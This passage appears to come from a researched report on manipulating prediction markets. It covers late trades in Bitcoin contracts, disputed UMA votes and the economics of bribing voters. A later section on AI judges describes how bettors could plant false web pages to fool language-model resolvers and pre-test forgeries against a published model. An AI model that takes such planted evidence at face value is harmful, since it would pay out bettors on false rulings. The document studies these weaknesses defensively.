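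In the model, either a manipulator or an ordinary bettor buys a contract that pays if an asset finishes above a set price. A trader who may know the asset's true value then trades it. Just before settlement, the manipulator can buy the asset to raise its price. Dealers in the asset see every order but not who sent it.

A manipulator who holds Yes has no reason to buy the asset if its price has already risen. If the price has fallen, the manipulator can buy the asset to make the contract more likely to pay out, but on average pays more than the asset is worth. Dealers expect this, so the more often manipulators take part, the less a late purchase moves the price. The manipulator therefore earns most by taking part only some of the time.

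The dealers' suspicion hurts ordinary bettors. If the price falls early and an honest buyer then arrives, the purchase would bring the price back to the line in a market without manipulators. When manipulators are present, dealers suspect the buyer might be one and raise the price by less, so it ends below the line. In one worked example, a person who pays 50 cents for Yes has a 47% chance of collecting instead of 50%. Part of the loss goes to the manipulator and part to the contract's own market maker, even though it buys and sells at the same price.

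The asset's closing price also becomes less informative, because late orders reflect bets as well as views about value, but the asset becomes easier to trade, because dealers worry less that a late buyer knows something they don't. The data match both predictions. In windows where the bet was nearly even, the orders waiting near the market price on Binance were about 19% larger at the close than in other windows. About a quarter of the price move in the final ten seconds reversed in the next ten, compared with a tenth in other windows. The harm to Bitcoin holders is slight, since the median five-minute move was 0.07%, though someone who trades in the final seconds may get a slightly worse price.

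Dai and colleagues studied 56 days of trading and labeled a window as manipulated if its late orders were among the most unusual 10%. In those windows, 821 wallets made $8.2 million, market makers lost $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million. That last group lost $4,715 per manipulated window, about 20 times as much as in a normal one.

These totals probably overstate the transfer, because a wallet had to make at least $2,000 in the manipulated windows to count as a manipulator. The frequent upsets of heavy favorites are better evidence, since Dai and colleagues chose the windows only by the size of the late orders.

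Hedging is the main innocent explanation. A market maker who has sold Yes contracts might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. But when a contract is almost certain to pay or to fail, its value barely changes with small moves in Bitcoin's price, so there is little to hedge in the windows with the most striking upsets. Hedging should also build up gradually as the market maker sells contracts, but net buying on Binance was close to zero until late in the window, and about $1.7 million arrived in the final ten seconds.

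Manipulated windows were more common when trading was thin. Weekends accounted for 44% of manipulated windows, compared with 27% of normal ones. In August 2026 Kalshi began listing fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver. The weak effect in fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts is reassuring, but contracts of the same length could be less safe when fewer people are trading, whether because of the asset or the hour.

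## Who rules on disputed outcomes, and can the ruling be bought?

A bettor who can't change an event or its record can still try to change the ruling. On Polymarket's offshore exchange, holders of the UMA token have the final say on most contracts, and many of them also bet on Polymarket.

### From proposal to vote

UMA is also the name of the project that issues the token and runs the oracle. According to Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, which they forfeit if the proposal is wrong or premature. Anyone then has two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

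The first challenge to a proposed outcome cancels the proposal and opens a second round, in which someone proposes an outcome again. Nechepurenko's *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) puts the median wait for the second proposal at 5 to 48 minutes, depending on which version of the system handled the contract. Only a challenge to the second proposal sends the question to a vote of the token holders. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*, in early December 2026 traders twice challenged a Yes proposal on a contract about bitcoin moving out of wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unknown creator, so the contract went to final review.

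Both sides then have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence on UMA's server on Discord, a chat service. The vote takes about two more days, and a disputed contract takes four to six days in all. Voters must first "stake" their tokens, which means locking them up where the system can take some away. There is no minimum stake, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens staked. According to UMA, voters submit encrypted votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24.

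The secrecy is meant to stop voters from copying each other. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* bases this on the idea of a Schelling point, the answer people choose when they can't coordinate and each tries to guess what the others will choose. If voters really are independent, the truth is the most natural guess.

UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires votes from at least five million tokens for a ruling, with 65% of all staked tokens on the same side. A vote that falls short goes to another round, and after four such failures the voters can delete the question. Polymarket can step in if the delay causes problems, according to Polymarket Guide.

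UMA takes 0.1% of the stake of anyone who votes on the losing side or doesn't vote, and gives it to the voters on the winning side. Someone with $100,000 staked loses $100. UMA also pays stakers a steady reward, and it set the penalty so that a staker who misses every vote, or gets every vote wrong, roughly breaks even over a year. UMA counts a vote as wrong only when it is on the losing side, so a majority that votes for a falsehood pays no penalty and receives the penalties of those who voted for the truth.

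### How often people challenge a proposal

Challenges are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,334 challenges to 2,123,464 proposals up to September 1, 2026, or about one in 490. They involved 2,358 markets, well under 1% of those settled through UMA. Nechepurenko's data, which end in about late 2025, include 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposals, or 1%. The rate may have fallen because Polymarket has since listed huge numbers of routine contracts, but the two datasets may also cover different parts of the platform.

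The number of disputed markets is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues found usable data for 3,029 markets challenged before June 2026, more than Jia and colleagues found by September. Both counts are between 0.1% and 0.15% of the 2.1 million settlements.

Most disputes that reach a vote are about timing. Liu and colleagues found that in 1,792 (54%) of 3,323 rulings from before June 2026, voters decided that the proposal came too early. Another 25% ended in Yes, 19% ended in No, and the remaining 2% had no clear answer. An early proposal is usually an honest mistake or an attempt to be first to the reward, and the same answer may be right a week later.

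Some disputed markets are very large, so counting them understates their importance. Two of them, on whether Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit and on peace between the United States and Iran, had a combined volume of $587 million. These two, out of 2.37 million markets, accounted for about 0.5% of all trading in the offshore platform's history.

People also keep betting after a dispute starts, as the Beit Shemesh contract showed. Jia and colleagues found that the median disputed market had a new trade within an hour, and that trading peaked about seven hours after the dispute began.

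A false proposal can also succeed without a vote if nobody notices it within two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* explains that this is how a contract on an Astros–Dodgers baseball game was settled wrongly. It notes that the process works "assuming someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals".

### Kalshi and price feeds

Kalshi's staff decide outcomes without a vote, so a bettor who wants a false ruling has to corrupt the source or someone inside the company. An employee can correct an obvious mistake at once, but traders have to trust the company that wrote the rules to apply them fairly. Kalshi earns fees whoever wins, and the CFTC regulates it, so it has more to lose from a crooked ruling than it could normally gain. This approach also takes more work, because staff are responsible for every contract, not just the one in several hundred that someone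 disputes.

Some contracts need no judgment. Polymarket settles its "up or down" crypto contracts by comparing two average prices from Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains. The result depends only on those prices, so there is nobody to persuade or bribe. But a bettor can move the price itself, as the five-minute Bitcoin contracts showed. Price feeds also can't settle questions such as whether two governments have reached an agreement.

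### The mineral deal

In March 2025, UMA's token holders voted for a false ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. The bettor who proposed Yes, known as 50-Pence, defended the proposal in DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore*. 50-Pence pointed out that the US Treasury secretary had said on television that there would be a deal the next day, and argued that the deal's later collapse did not undo the announcement. "I do not win because I cheat," 50-Pence said. A pseudonymous investigator cited by DL News said the wallet that made the proposal had $200,000 on Yes.

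This defense is weak because the contract asked whether Ukraine would agree to a deal before April, and a minister's promise of a deal tomorrow is only a forecast. Since the deadline had not passed, the right ruling was "too early", the ruling voters reach in most disputes.

There are two accounts of why the voters got it wrong, and both could be true. A person with direct knowledge told DL News that the proposer chose a weekend, when fewer people were watching, and that others then flooded the evidence thread with posts urging voters to choose Yes. Polymarket blamed a single large token holder and called the episode an "unprecedented" attack, according to a report in The Block that Liu and colleagues cite. DL News reports no evidence that anyone paid voters, so persuasion and concentrated voting power seem more likely causes than bribery.

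The attempt was cheap for anyone who already held Yes shares. Suppose a bettor has 200,000 shares that will be worthless if the market resolves correctly, and would lose a $750 bond on each of two false proposals if the attempt failed. The bettor is risking $1,500 for a chance at $200,000, and so profits on average if the attempt works more than about 0.7% of the time. The price of the shares doesn't affect this calculation because the bettor has already paid it.

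### Zelensky's suit

The second dispute was over the meaning of "suit." Polymarket's users bet on whether Zelensky, who had dressed in military style since the invasion, would wear a suit before July 2025. On June 25 he appeared in an outfit that the BBC and the *New York Post* called a suit, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. The first answer was Yes, but the final answer, nine days and several challenges later, was No.

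The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts the market's volume at $242 million, with more than 57% of it, or about $138 million, traded in the last six days, after the market should have been settled. It also reports that UMA's voters ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. The losing side called the decision a scam, but a voter with no bet could have chosen No in good faith, because the jacket didn't look like a suit or because consistency with the May ruling seemed fair. The May ruling would also have helped anyone trying to guess how others would vote.

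One way to tell a bought ruling from an ambiguous rule is to ask whether people with no money on the contract would have agreed on the answer beforehand. Most would have said there was no mineral deal yet, but they would have split on the suit. A peace contract in June 2026 was also ambiguous. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, while the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Liu and colleagues describe another ambiguous contract, on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin by a deadline. Strategy had, but it disclosed the sale only after the deadline. The contract was ruled No, and traders sued Polymarket over the ruling in July 2026.

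Larger penalties would deter voters who knowingly back a falsehood, but they would also punish honest voters who read an unclear rule differently. Unclear rules need better drafting or a clarification before the vote. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by the creators of Polymarket's contracts. In 83% of the cases that could be matched to a request for a ruling, the clarification came after the request existed and before anyone had proposed an outcome. The system can create the request long before the event, so people may already hold shares when the rule is clarified, and some of them will lose money as a result. Under Polymarket's policy, a clarification may not change the question's fundamental intent.

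An ambiguous rule also makes it easier to hide an attempt to influence the vote. Four bettors told DL News that a group of large traders looks for contracts that could plausibly go either way, then uses comments and chat posts to make its preferred answer look like the consensus. The two traders they named denied it, one calling it an "urban legend". DL News could not verify that the group coordinates, but it found that prominent members of a private chat channel had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost on them. Skilled traders who read the rules closely could have the same record.

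### The voters and their bets

Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for the outcome of disputes and leave them to UMA, according to DL News. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that a *Wall Street Journal* analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

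The second figure is hard to interpret because it would include a voter with a hundred tokens and a $20 bet, and could miss voters who bet from wallets that nobody has linked to them. The concentration of votes is more worrying. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power, and Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that nine wallets cast about half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years. A bettor who wants to influence a ruling therefore needs to approach only a few people. But these people own the most tokens and would lose the most if a scandal made the tokens worthless.

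Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, told DL News that voters generally treat people with large positions in ambiguous markets "with suspicion" and that the rules encourage them to vote for what they believe. Several bettors said the penalty instead makes voters follow the crowd. DL News saw a message in which a token holder admitted voting against their own view of a market, and another in which a holder said prominent bettors often asked for votes.

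In 26 of 30 recent disputes, at least 95% of the votes went to the winning side. Herding could explain this, but honest voting would produce the same result if most disputes were as simple as a premature proposal. A better test would include only disputes over ambiguous rules, where independent voters should often disagree. The secret ballot alone can't prevent herding, because the arguments beforehand are public and voters can see which side seems to be winning.

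### What it would cost to corrupt a vote

A vote is secure if the people able to corrupt it would lose more by doing so than they could win. UMA relies on the value of its token for this security. As more money depends on its rulings, the token must rise in value so that a controlling share costs more than a false ruling could earn.

Suppose voters have staked tokens worth $20 million, and one group holds 65% of them, worth $13 million. The group also owns a million Yes shares in a contract whose true answer is No. If its members vote Yes, they win the vote and collect $1 million on the shares. They pay no penalty, and they receive another $7,000, which is 0.1% of the $7 million staked by everyone who voted No. The attack loses money only if the resulting scandal lowers the token's price by more than about 7.7%, because the group's own tokens would then lose more than $1 million in value.

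Such a drop is quite possible but not certain, and its size doesn't depend on how much the group won. Liu and colleagues make the same objection and add that a fall in the token's price doesn't repay the holders of No.

Buying votes could be cheaper than buying tokens. The owner of the million Yes shares could promise all the other voters that if they vote Yes and Yes loses, the owner will cover their 0.1% penalty and add a little extra. If Yes loses, voters who accepted come out slightly ahead of those who refused. If Yes wins, they avoid a penalty and the owner owes them nothing. Counting only penalties and bribes, each voter does better by accepting, whatever the others do. The owner would owe holders of $13 million in tokens at most a little over $13,000.

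The published accounts of the mineral deal and the suit describe no such offer. An offer made to many voters would be hard to keep quiet, and large holders have reason to refuse it if they think accepting it would damage the token. Presumably, many voters are also honest. But the 0.1% penalty adds very little to these defenses.

### UMA's reforms

UMA introduced staking and the penalty in early 2023, together with a procedure for bypassing a vote if the system fails. It has since raised the share of tokens that must agree to 65%. The higher threshold makes a false ruling harder to buy, but it also lets a group with slightly more than 35% of the staked tokens block any ruling, even a true one. Under a simple majority, the group would need half. The higher threshold is probably still better, because blocking a ruling delays the payout but doesn't win the bet.

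Nechepurenko describes another reform, a newer version of UMA's oracle that can accept proposed outcomes only from a list of approved addresses. Polymarket still says on its own page that anyone can propose an outcome, and Nechepurenko warns that a list in force today doesn't show which rules applied to a past contract.

Limiting proposals to approved proposers should reduce premature proposals, which caused more than half of the rulings Liu and colleagues studied. It would also have kept an ordinary bettor from proposing Yes on the mineral deal. But it doesn't change who votes. A bettor can still challenge a correct proposal, challenge the second one too, and so send the question to the token holders for $1,500 in bonds.

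### Putting enough money at risk

In November 2026 Liu and colleagues published a protocol that ties the penalty to the size of the bet. Proposals and challenges work as they do now, but the vote itself changes. For each disputed contract, the system estimates G, the most that anybody could gain from a false ruling, from the money still riding on the contract. If a group needs a share *a* of the votes to control the result, the total stake S committed to that contract must satisfy

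S ≥ G / a

If G is $1 million and *a* is 65%, the vote goes ahead only once voters have committed at least $1.54 million. Anyone able to force a false ruling then has at least 65% of that, or $1 million, at risk.

Winners collect as soon as the vote is decided, but the voters' stake stays locked for a further period, such as 48 hours. During that time anyone can post a bond and appeal to a second, trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds the ruling false, the payout stands, but the voters who supported the ruling lose their stake, which compensates the people they harmed. Under UMA's rules, attackers can keep their entire stake, even though the $20 million staked in the earlier example is 13 times the required amount.

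A voter may use the same tokens to back several contracts, but only up to a limit. Someone with $1 million staked could be the sole backer of one contract that needs $600,000, but not of two, because together they need $1.2 million. When several voters back the same contract, they split the required stake in proportion to the amount each committed. Liu and colleagues prove that if every contract has enough stake and no voter is over the limit, no group can profit from corrupting any combination of contracts.

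Their second result concerns whether enough people will vote. Checking the evidence takes time, so each contract offers a fixed reward that its voters divide in proportion to their stakes. Suppose three voters have $1 million, $600,000 and $100,000, and each would need to spend $4 worth of time on the $1 million contract above. A reward of $11 attracts enough of them. The first two stake $1.6 million between them and receive about $6.90 and $4.10. The third would get only 65 cents, so does not vote.

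Finding the cheapest reward is computationally hard in general, even for a single contract, so Liu and colleagues use a shortcut. It considers voters in order of their checking cost per dollar of stake and adds each one who would still profit by joining. They prove that no voter would then gain by joining or leaving the resulting group.

A test of the protocol on past Polymarket disputes used the actual amounts of money at stake and the actual holdings of UMA's voters. Nobody knows what it costs a voter to check a contract, so the test ran 1,000 simulations of each contract at each of three assumed cost levels.

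| Average cost for one voter to check | Reward sufficient for 99% of contracts |
|---|---|
| $0.20 (a search done largely by AI) | about $20 |
| $1 (about 5 minutes of a person's time) | about $120 |
| $4 (about 20 minutes) | about $480 |

A single forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these rewards. They are low because one or two large holders can often supply all the stake that a contract needs. The protocol would therefore ensure that those few holders have enough to lose, but it would not spread the rulings among more people.

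In 24 of the disputed markets, all of UMA's staked tokens together were worth less than the protocol would require, and the possible gain from a false ruling (G) was larger than the stake needed to control the vote. G is calculated as if one group held every losing share, which is unlikely, so the real danger was smaller. But these must have been among the largest disputed markets, and the protocol would send contracts like them straight to the trusted reviewer.

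The proofs rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that somebody appeals every false ruling and the reviewer always gets it right. The system's security therefore depends on an authority much like Kalshi's staff, although one that handles far fewer cases. The second is that each question has a correct answer that voters can find. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous contracts for this reason, and mention the suit as an example. Their protocol could have punished the voters in the mineral deal, but it can't settle a dispute about what "permanent" means.

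The guarantee can fail if betting continues during a dispute, because the simulation sets G as the money at stake when someone first challenges the proposal. On the evening of the strike near Beit Shemesh, the market on it had about $200,000 at stake, for which the formula requires a stake of about $308,000. After further betting during the dispute, one trader stood to win $1.6 million. To keep its guarantee, the exchange would have to stop trading when a dispute begins or keep raising the required stake until the vote is over.

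## Can AI models settle bets without being fooled by planted evidence?

A language model can rule on a contract in minutes and has no bets of its own. But it relies on written sources to determine what happened, and a bettor may be able to write some of them.

### The case for AI judges

Votes on disputed Polymarket contracts take days, and Kalshi relies on its staff for every ruling. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes writing an AI judge into the contract instead. The contract would name the exact version of the model, its instructions and the sources it may read, and the blockchain would record these terms before trading starts. After the event, the model's answer would decide who gets paid. Traders could inspect the terms before betting, and nobody could bribe the model.

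Hall concedes that models make mistakes but argues that a judge only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its tendencies. However, predictability also helps fakers, who could privately test whether an invented story fools the published model before buying any contracts. A bettor who hopes to mislead UMA's voters can't test a story on them this way.

### How an AI judge reaches an answer

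UMA has run an experimental judge, the Optimistic Truth Bot, alongside its human proposers since March 2025. According to UMA (2025), the bot first sorts questions into prices, sports and everything else. For a price or a score, it runs a short script that fetches the number from an exchange or a sports data service. For other questions, it uses Perplexity, an AI search service, and deletes any sentence in the reply that lacks a link. The bot can answer Yes, No, 50-50 or "Too Early".

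A checking program then rejects the answer if Polymarket's price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite outcome, and sends the question back with a note about the problem. After four failed attempts, the bot answers "Too Early", waits five minutes and starts again.

The price check should stop a false story that traders don't believe. However, the price reflects the ruling traders expect, which may not match what happened. If they think a forged report will convince the bot, they have a reason to buy the false side, and the check fails.

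### Five models and 259 disputes

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets that now have a final ruling. The markets came from a pool of 558 disputes, about a third of them over sports, a fifth over politics and a sixth over crypto. Each model could search the web and answered every question three times. Wen and colleagues compared the majority answer with UMA's final ruling.

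| Model | Answers that matched UMA's ruling | Markets with the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 of 259 (90%) | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89%) | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88%) | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78%) | 64% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 (71%) | 86% |

Only four markets separate the top three models, so their ranking means little. GPT-4o's answers varied between runs in more than a third of the markets, so an exchange that asked it only once would sometimes have paid out based on chance.

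Matching 90% of rulings on disputed questions is impressive, but the test was probably easier than it looks. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model that ignored the instruction could have found the ruling itself. In disputes over premature proposals, the answer may also have become obvious by the final ruling. Wen and colleagues also do not report how many of the 259 markets ended in No, so readers cannot compare the models with a judge that always answered No.

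### Matching a ruling is not the same as being right

The test measures how well a model predicts the decisions of UMA's voters, who can be wrong. By this measure, a model that found no mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States in March 2025 would have been scored as wrong.

If the voters got 5% of the 259 markets wrong, DeepSeek's true accuracy could be from about 85% to about 95%, depending on how many of their mistakes it shared. The agreement rate would be the same in either case.

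Some questions have no answer that everyone would accept. Hall describes a contract on Venezuela's presidential election that drew more than $6 million in trading. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The contract's outcome depended on whether official information or a consensus of credible reporting should count. An AI judge can apply either standard consistently, but somebody has to choose one before people bet.

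### Three models on Kalshi's questions

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models judge better than one, using 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed after the start of May 2025. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date. DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model then read the same sources. The thesis calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 nano in one place and GPT-4o in another.

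Each model alone matched Kalshi's ruling on 81% to 82% of the questions. A vote that gave more weight to confident answers matched it on 83.4%, only 12 questions more than the best single model. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

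In another version, the models could change their answers after reading each other's reasoning. That version matched only 76% of the rulings, a drop of seven percentage points. Kota attributes the drop to confident but wrong models persuading others to abandon the right answer, but the thesis's own counts don't support this. The models changed 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, a net loss of only two. They must already have been doing worse before they saw each other's arguments, perhaps because this version used different prompts.

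Many of the errors came from treating missing evidence as a No. Kalshi had ruled that the actor Glen Powell did host *Saturday Night Live*, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered No. They also answered No on whether the S&P 500 had passed 6,699.99, because the search had returned only old forecasts. This can benefit a bettor who holds No even if nobody plants a false page, because the judge can be wrong whenever its search misses the true one. Other errors were misreadings. When asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, one model looked for a performer of that name.

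Accuracy also depended on the subject. The weighted vote matched 93% of Kalshi's rulings on sports and 91% on elections, but 79% on politics, 66% on crypto and 58% on companies. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025), a test by the data company Chainlink, found a similar pattern with GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. The model was right on 99.7% of sports questions and about 85% of those on politics and crypto. Every market in that test had more than $100,000 in trading, so most of the events probably got plenty of press coverage.

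The models in all three tests are more than a year old. Newer ones should misread fewer sources, but they will still miss reports that their search tools don't return.

### Sending hard cases to people

Kota worked out afterward which questions an exchange should have sent to human judges, without sending any. The best guide was whether the models agreed, followed by their stated confidence.

| Models' answers | Questions | Matched Kalshi's ruling |
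|---|---|---|
| All three agreed, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All three agreed, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

If the exchange had automatically settled only the 563 questions in the top group, people would have had to rule on the other 626, or 53% of the total. The models disagreed with Kalshi on 12 of the 563. At that rate, an exchange with 10,000 contracts a week would settle about 4,700 automatically and get about 100 of them wrong. The rate on new questions could be higher, because Kota set the confidence cutoff using the same questions that are in the table.

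Sending people only the questions on which the models disagreed would have been much less effective, because all three models agreed on 114 of the 203 questions that a simple majority vote got wrong.

### Pages written for the judge

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kota planted false evidence, so these error rates reflect only ordinary mistakes. Kota warns that a misleading page in a shared search result would reach all three models at once, but suggests that if it fooled only two of them, the split vote would at least bring in a person.

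Whether that would work depends on how often the same page fools several models. Suppose the Harrow Bridge contract relied on news reports, and a false report would fool any one model 30% of the time. The exchange asks two models and pays automatically only if they agree. If their errors were unrelated, the report would fool both 9% of the time. If they failed together as often as DeepSeek and Llama did, it would fool both 23% of the time. A Yes share costs 20 cents, so the fraud loses money on average in the first case and makes money, before other costs, in the second. The overlap could be even greater for a page written to convince both models.

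A false page should be more effective on an obscure question. A false story about a presidential election would be outnumbered by hundreds of true reports, but a search on a county road closure may return only two pages. However, thin trading on obscure questions would limit the faker's winnings.

Polymarket's AI-written news timelines show that search tools already pick up distorted stories. In CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center report that the timelines cited a pro-Russian network of websites more than a thousand times. On May 23, an entry beside a market on a US–Iran agreement credited the *Financial Times* with reporting that the two countries had reached a deal. The newspaper had reported only that they were getting closer to one, but the entry linked to a site in the network that had changed the story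 to say the deal was done.

Polymarket says the timelines play no role in its rulings, and nothing suggests that the site's authors were betting. But an AI judge working from the same material would have had a reason to rule Yes that appeared to come from the *Financial Times*. Telling an AI judge to trust major newspapers is therefore not enough if it can mislabel its sources. An ordinary program could check each page's web address before the model reads it.

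Hall recommends that contracts rely on several different sources, because planting a story in a major outlet is expensive, while planting one in a small outlet may be affordable. Vass and colleagues doubt that any fixed list of approved sources will last, and would prefer a system that keeps reassessing them. Kota proposes ranking sources by quality and letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient, but tested neither. Referral to people is the one defense here with measured results, which show only how well it catches honest errors. Someone planting evidence would try to produce a confident, unanimous answer, which the rule accepts without referral.

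Saving a copy of everything the model read, as Kota did, would also help, because a reviewer could later find the false page. This is useful only if the exchange waits before paying or can take the money back.

An AI judge does not protect the sources it relies on. If the Myrnohrad contract had used one and told it to follow the ISW map, the contract would have paid Yes on the false edit. Replacing voters with a language model, which nobody can threaten, would not have protected the reporter Emanuel Fabian, because the man who threatened him was not targeting the voters.

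Errors could be harder to notice if AI writes the news, trades on it and settles the bets. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, heavy reliance on AI for all three could create feedback loops. For example, a false story could move the price, and an AI judge that checks its answer against the price would then find support for the story.

### Where AI already takes part in rulings

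In July 2025, UMA described a bot that only published recommendations on X, while human proposers made the actual proposals. UMA's eventual goal, according to its launch announcement, is to connect the bot directly to the oracle. Kota puts the cost at about half a cent per ruling but gives two accuracy figures, about 90% in one place and 78% in another. People could still challenge the bot's proposals if it began making them.

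Kalshi uses AI to check its rulings but leaves the decision to its staff. One employee enters the outcome and another decides it independently, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*, which summarizes a Bloomberg interview with cofounder Luana Lopes Lara. Harrison, an internal agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, then checks whether both answers match its own. Complex cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, get a further review that can include the chief regulatory officer.

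A planted page would therefore have to mislead two people as well as the model. This protection is weaker if the employees see Harrison's answer before they decide. Kota cites research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, when it explained them.

Harrison also reviews draft contracts for ambiguous wording before Kalshi lists them. Wen and colleagues tested four models on a related task, predicting from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Finding a loophole in a draft is a narrower job than predicting a dispute. Kalshi also pays users who find flaws before trading starts. Wording can matter as much as evidence. In January 2026, a Netflix executive said "Warner Brothers" on an earnings call, and Kalshi ruled that this did not count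 as saying "Warner Bros".

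## Do markets pay people to expose fakes?

When a false report raises a contract's price, anyone who knows it is false can also profit by betting against it. In the Harrow Bridge example, the forged engineer's memo raised the Yes price from 20 cents to 35, so someone who knew about the forgery could buy No at 65 cents. If the bridge still has an 80% chance of staying open, No is worth 80 cents, and the buyer gains 15 cents a contract on average. In general, if a false report raises the price from an accurate t to f, betting against it earns an average of f − t per contract. The bettor can hold No until the payout, or publish proof of the forgery and sell once the Yes price falls back.

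If c is the cost of checking the report and q is the number of contracts the checker can buy, then:

expected profit = q(f − t) − c − fees − the cost of tying up the money

### How a manipulator can attract informed traders

Economists have argued that this payoff can make a market with manipulators more accurate than one without them. The model in Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, builds on one that Albert Kyle published in 1985. Kyle's version has an informed trader who knows what a contract is worth, "noise traders" who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker who sees only the total order and sets the price from it. The informed trader's average profit is

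½ × σv × σu

where σv is the typical distance between the contract's true value and its opening price, and σu is the typical size of the noise traders' net order. If σv is 10 cents and σu is 1,000 contracts, the profit is $50. If finding out the true value costs $80, nobody does the research, and the price stays about 10 cents off.

Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who is willing to lose money to move the price toward a target. The other traders know how strongly the manipulator wants this, but not what the target is. They correct for the push they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. The part they can't predict acts as extra noise. If it doubles σu to 2,000 contracts, the informed trader's profit doubles to $100. That covers the $80 cost of research, and the typical error falls from 10 cents to about 7.

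This result holds on average. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that a particular purchase can raise the price if other traders suspect the buyer knows something. He claims that the prospect of manipulators leads others to trade more and collect more information.

The model also assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, pay no fees and have unlimited budgets. In a passage reproduced on Overcoming Bias, Hanson and Oprea accept that readers can reasonably question how well such a model describes real markets. Bayesian Investor's *Manipulating Futures Markets* (2004), a blog post about an earlier version of the argument, objected that real traders dislike risk. A reply under the post pointed out that people in thin markets bet little compared with their wealth, so risk should hardly matter to them. That is fair, but small bets also earn little, which makes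 it harder to recover the cost of research.

Hanson cites two laboratory studies that support the theory, but another points the other way. In *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2010) found that determined manipulators with enough money could make a market's prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. The manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while the standing offers to buy and sell remained informative.

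The model fits false reports badly because the person who writes one may not trade at all. Debunkers can then win only the money lost by people who believed the report. After the Median Strategies poll of the Los Angeles mayoral race, about 20 Polymarket accounts bought thousands of contracts on Karen Bass. If they overpaid by 2 cents on each of 5,000 contracts, debunkers could have gained a total of $100 from them.

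### Kalshi's "filter for misinformation"

Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, told Michigan Public that election markets are "a filter for misinformation" because traders lose money when they act on bad information. As evidence, he said the markets barely reacted to the Median poll, while news outlets and a campaign treated it as real.

The small reaction counts in Kalshi's favor, but it also undercuts the idea that the market pays people to expose fakes. If a fake poll doesn't move the price, f − t is zero and nobody can profit from proving it false. Median's Wisconsin poll showed the same front-runner as the real polls and did not move the price, so a trader who discovered it was fake could not have profited from exposing it.

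The market price also did not show that the poll was fake, because a voter who saw Bass at 65 cents could not tell whether traders believed the poll. The poll trackers that left it out gave a clearer signal. Peoples and colleagues report that these included Real Clear Politics, *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne.

Some campaign professionals doubt that traders check polls at all. In NOTUS's *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns*, Eddie Vale, a consultant who worked for David Crowley in Wisconsin, calls the exchanges "reaction markets". Crowley won the Democratic primary for governor after Kalshi traders gave him a single-digit chance. The day before Michigan's Senate primary, Polymarket traders gave Abdul El-Sayed a chance of more than 98% and expected him to win by at least 15 points, in line with the polls. He won by less than one point.

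A few upsets are weak evidence that markets are inaccurate, because long shots should sometimes win. Kalshi's head of communications pointed NOTUS to a *Washington Post* analysis of 2,000 primary election markets, in which candidates priced at about 75% won about 75% of the time. But odds can be accurate on average even if traders don't detect fakes, because nearly all the polls they rely on are real.

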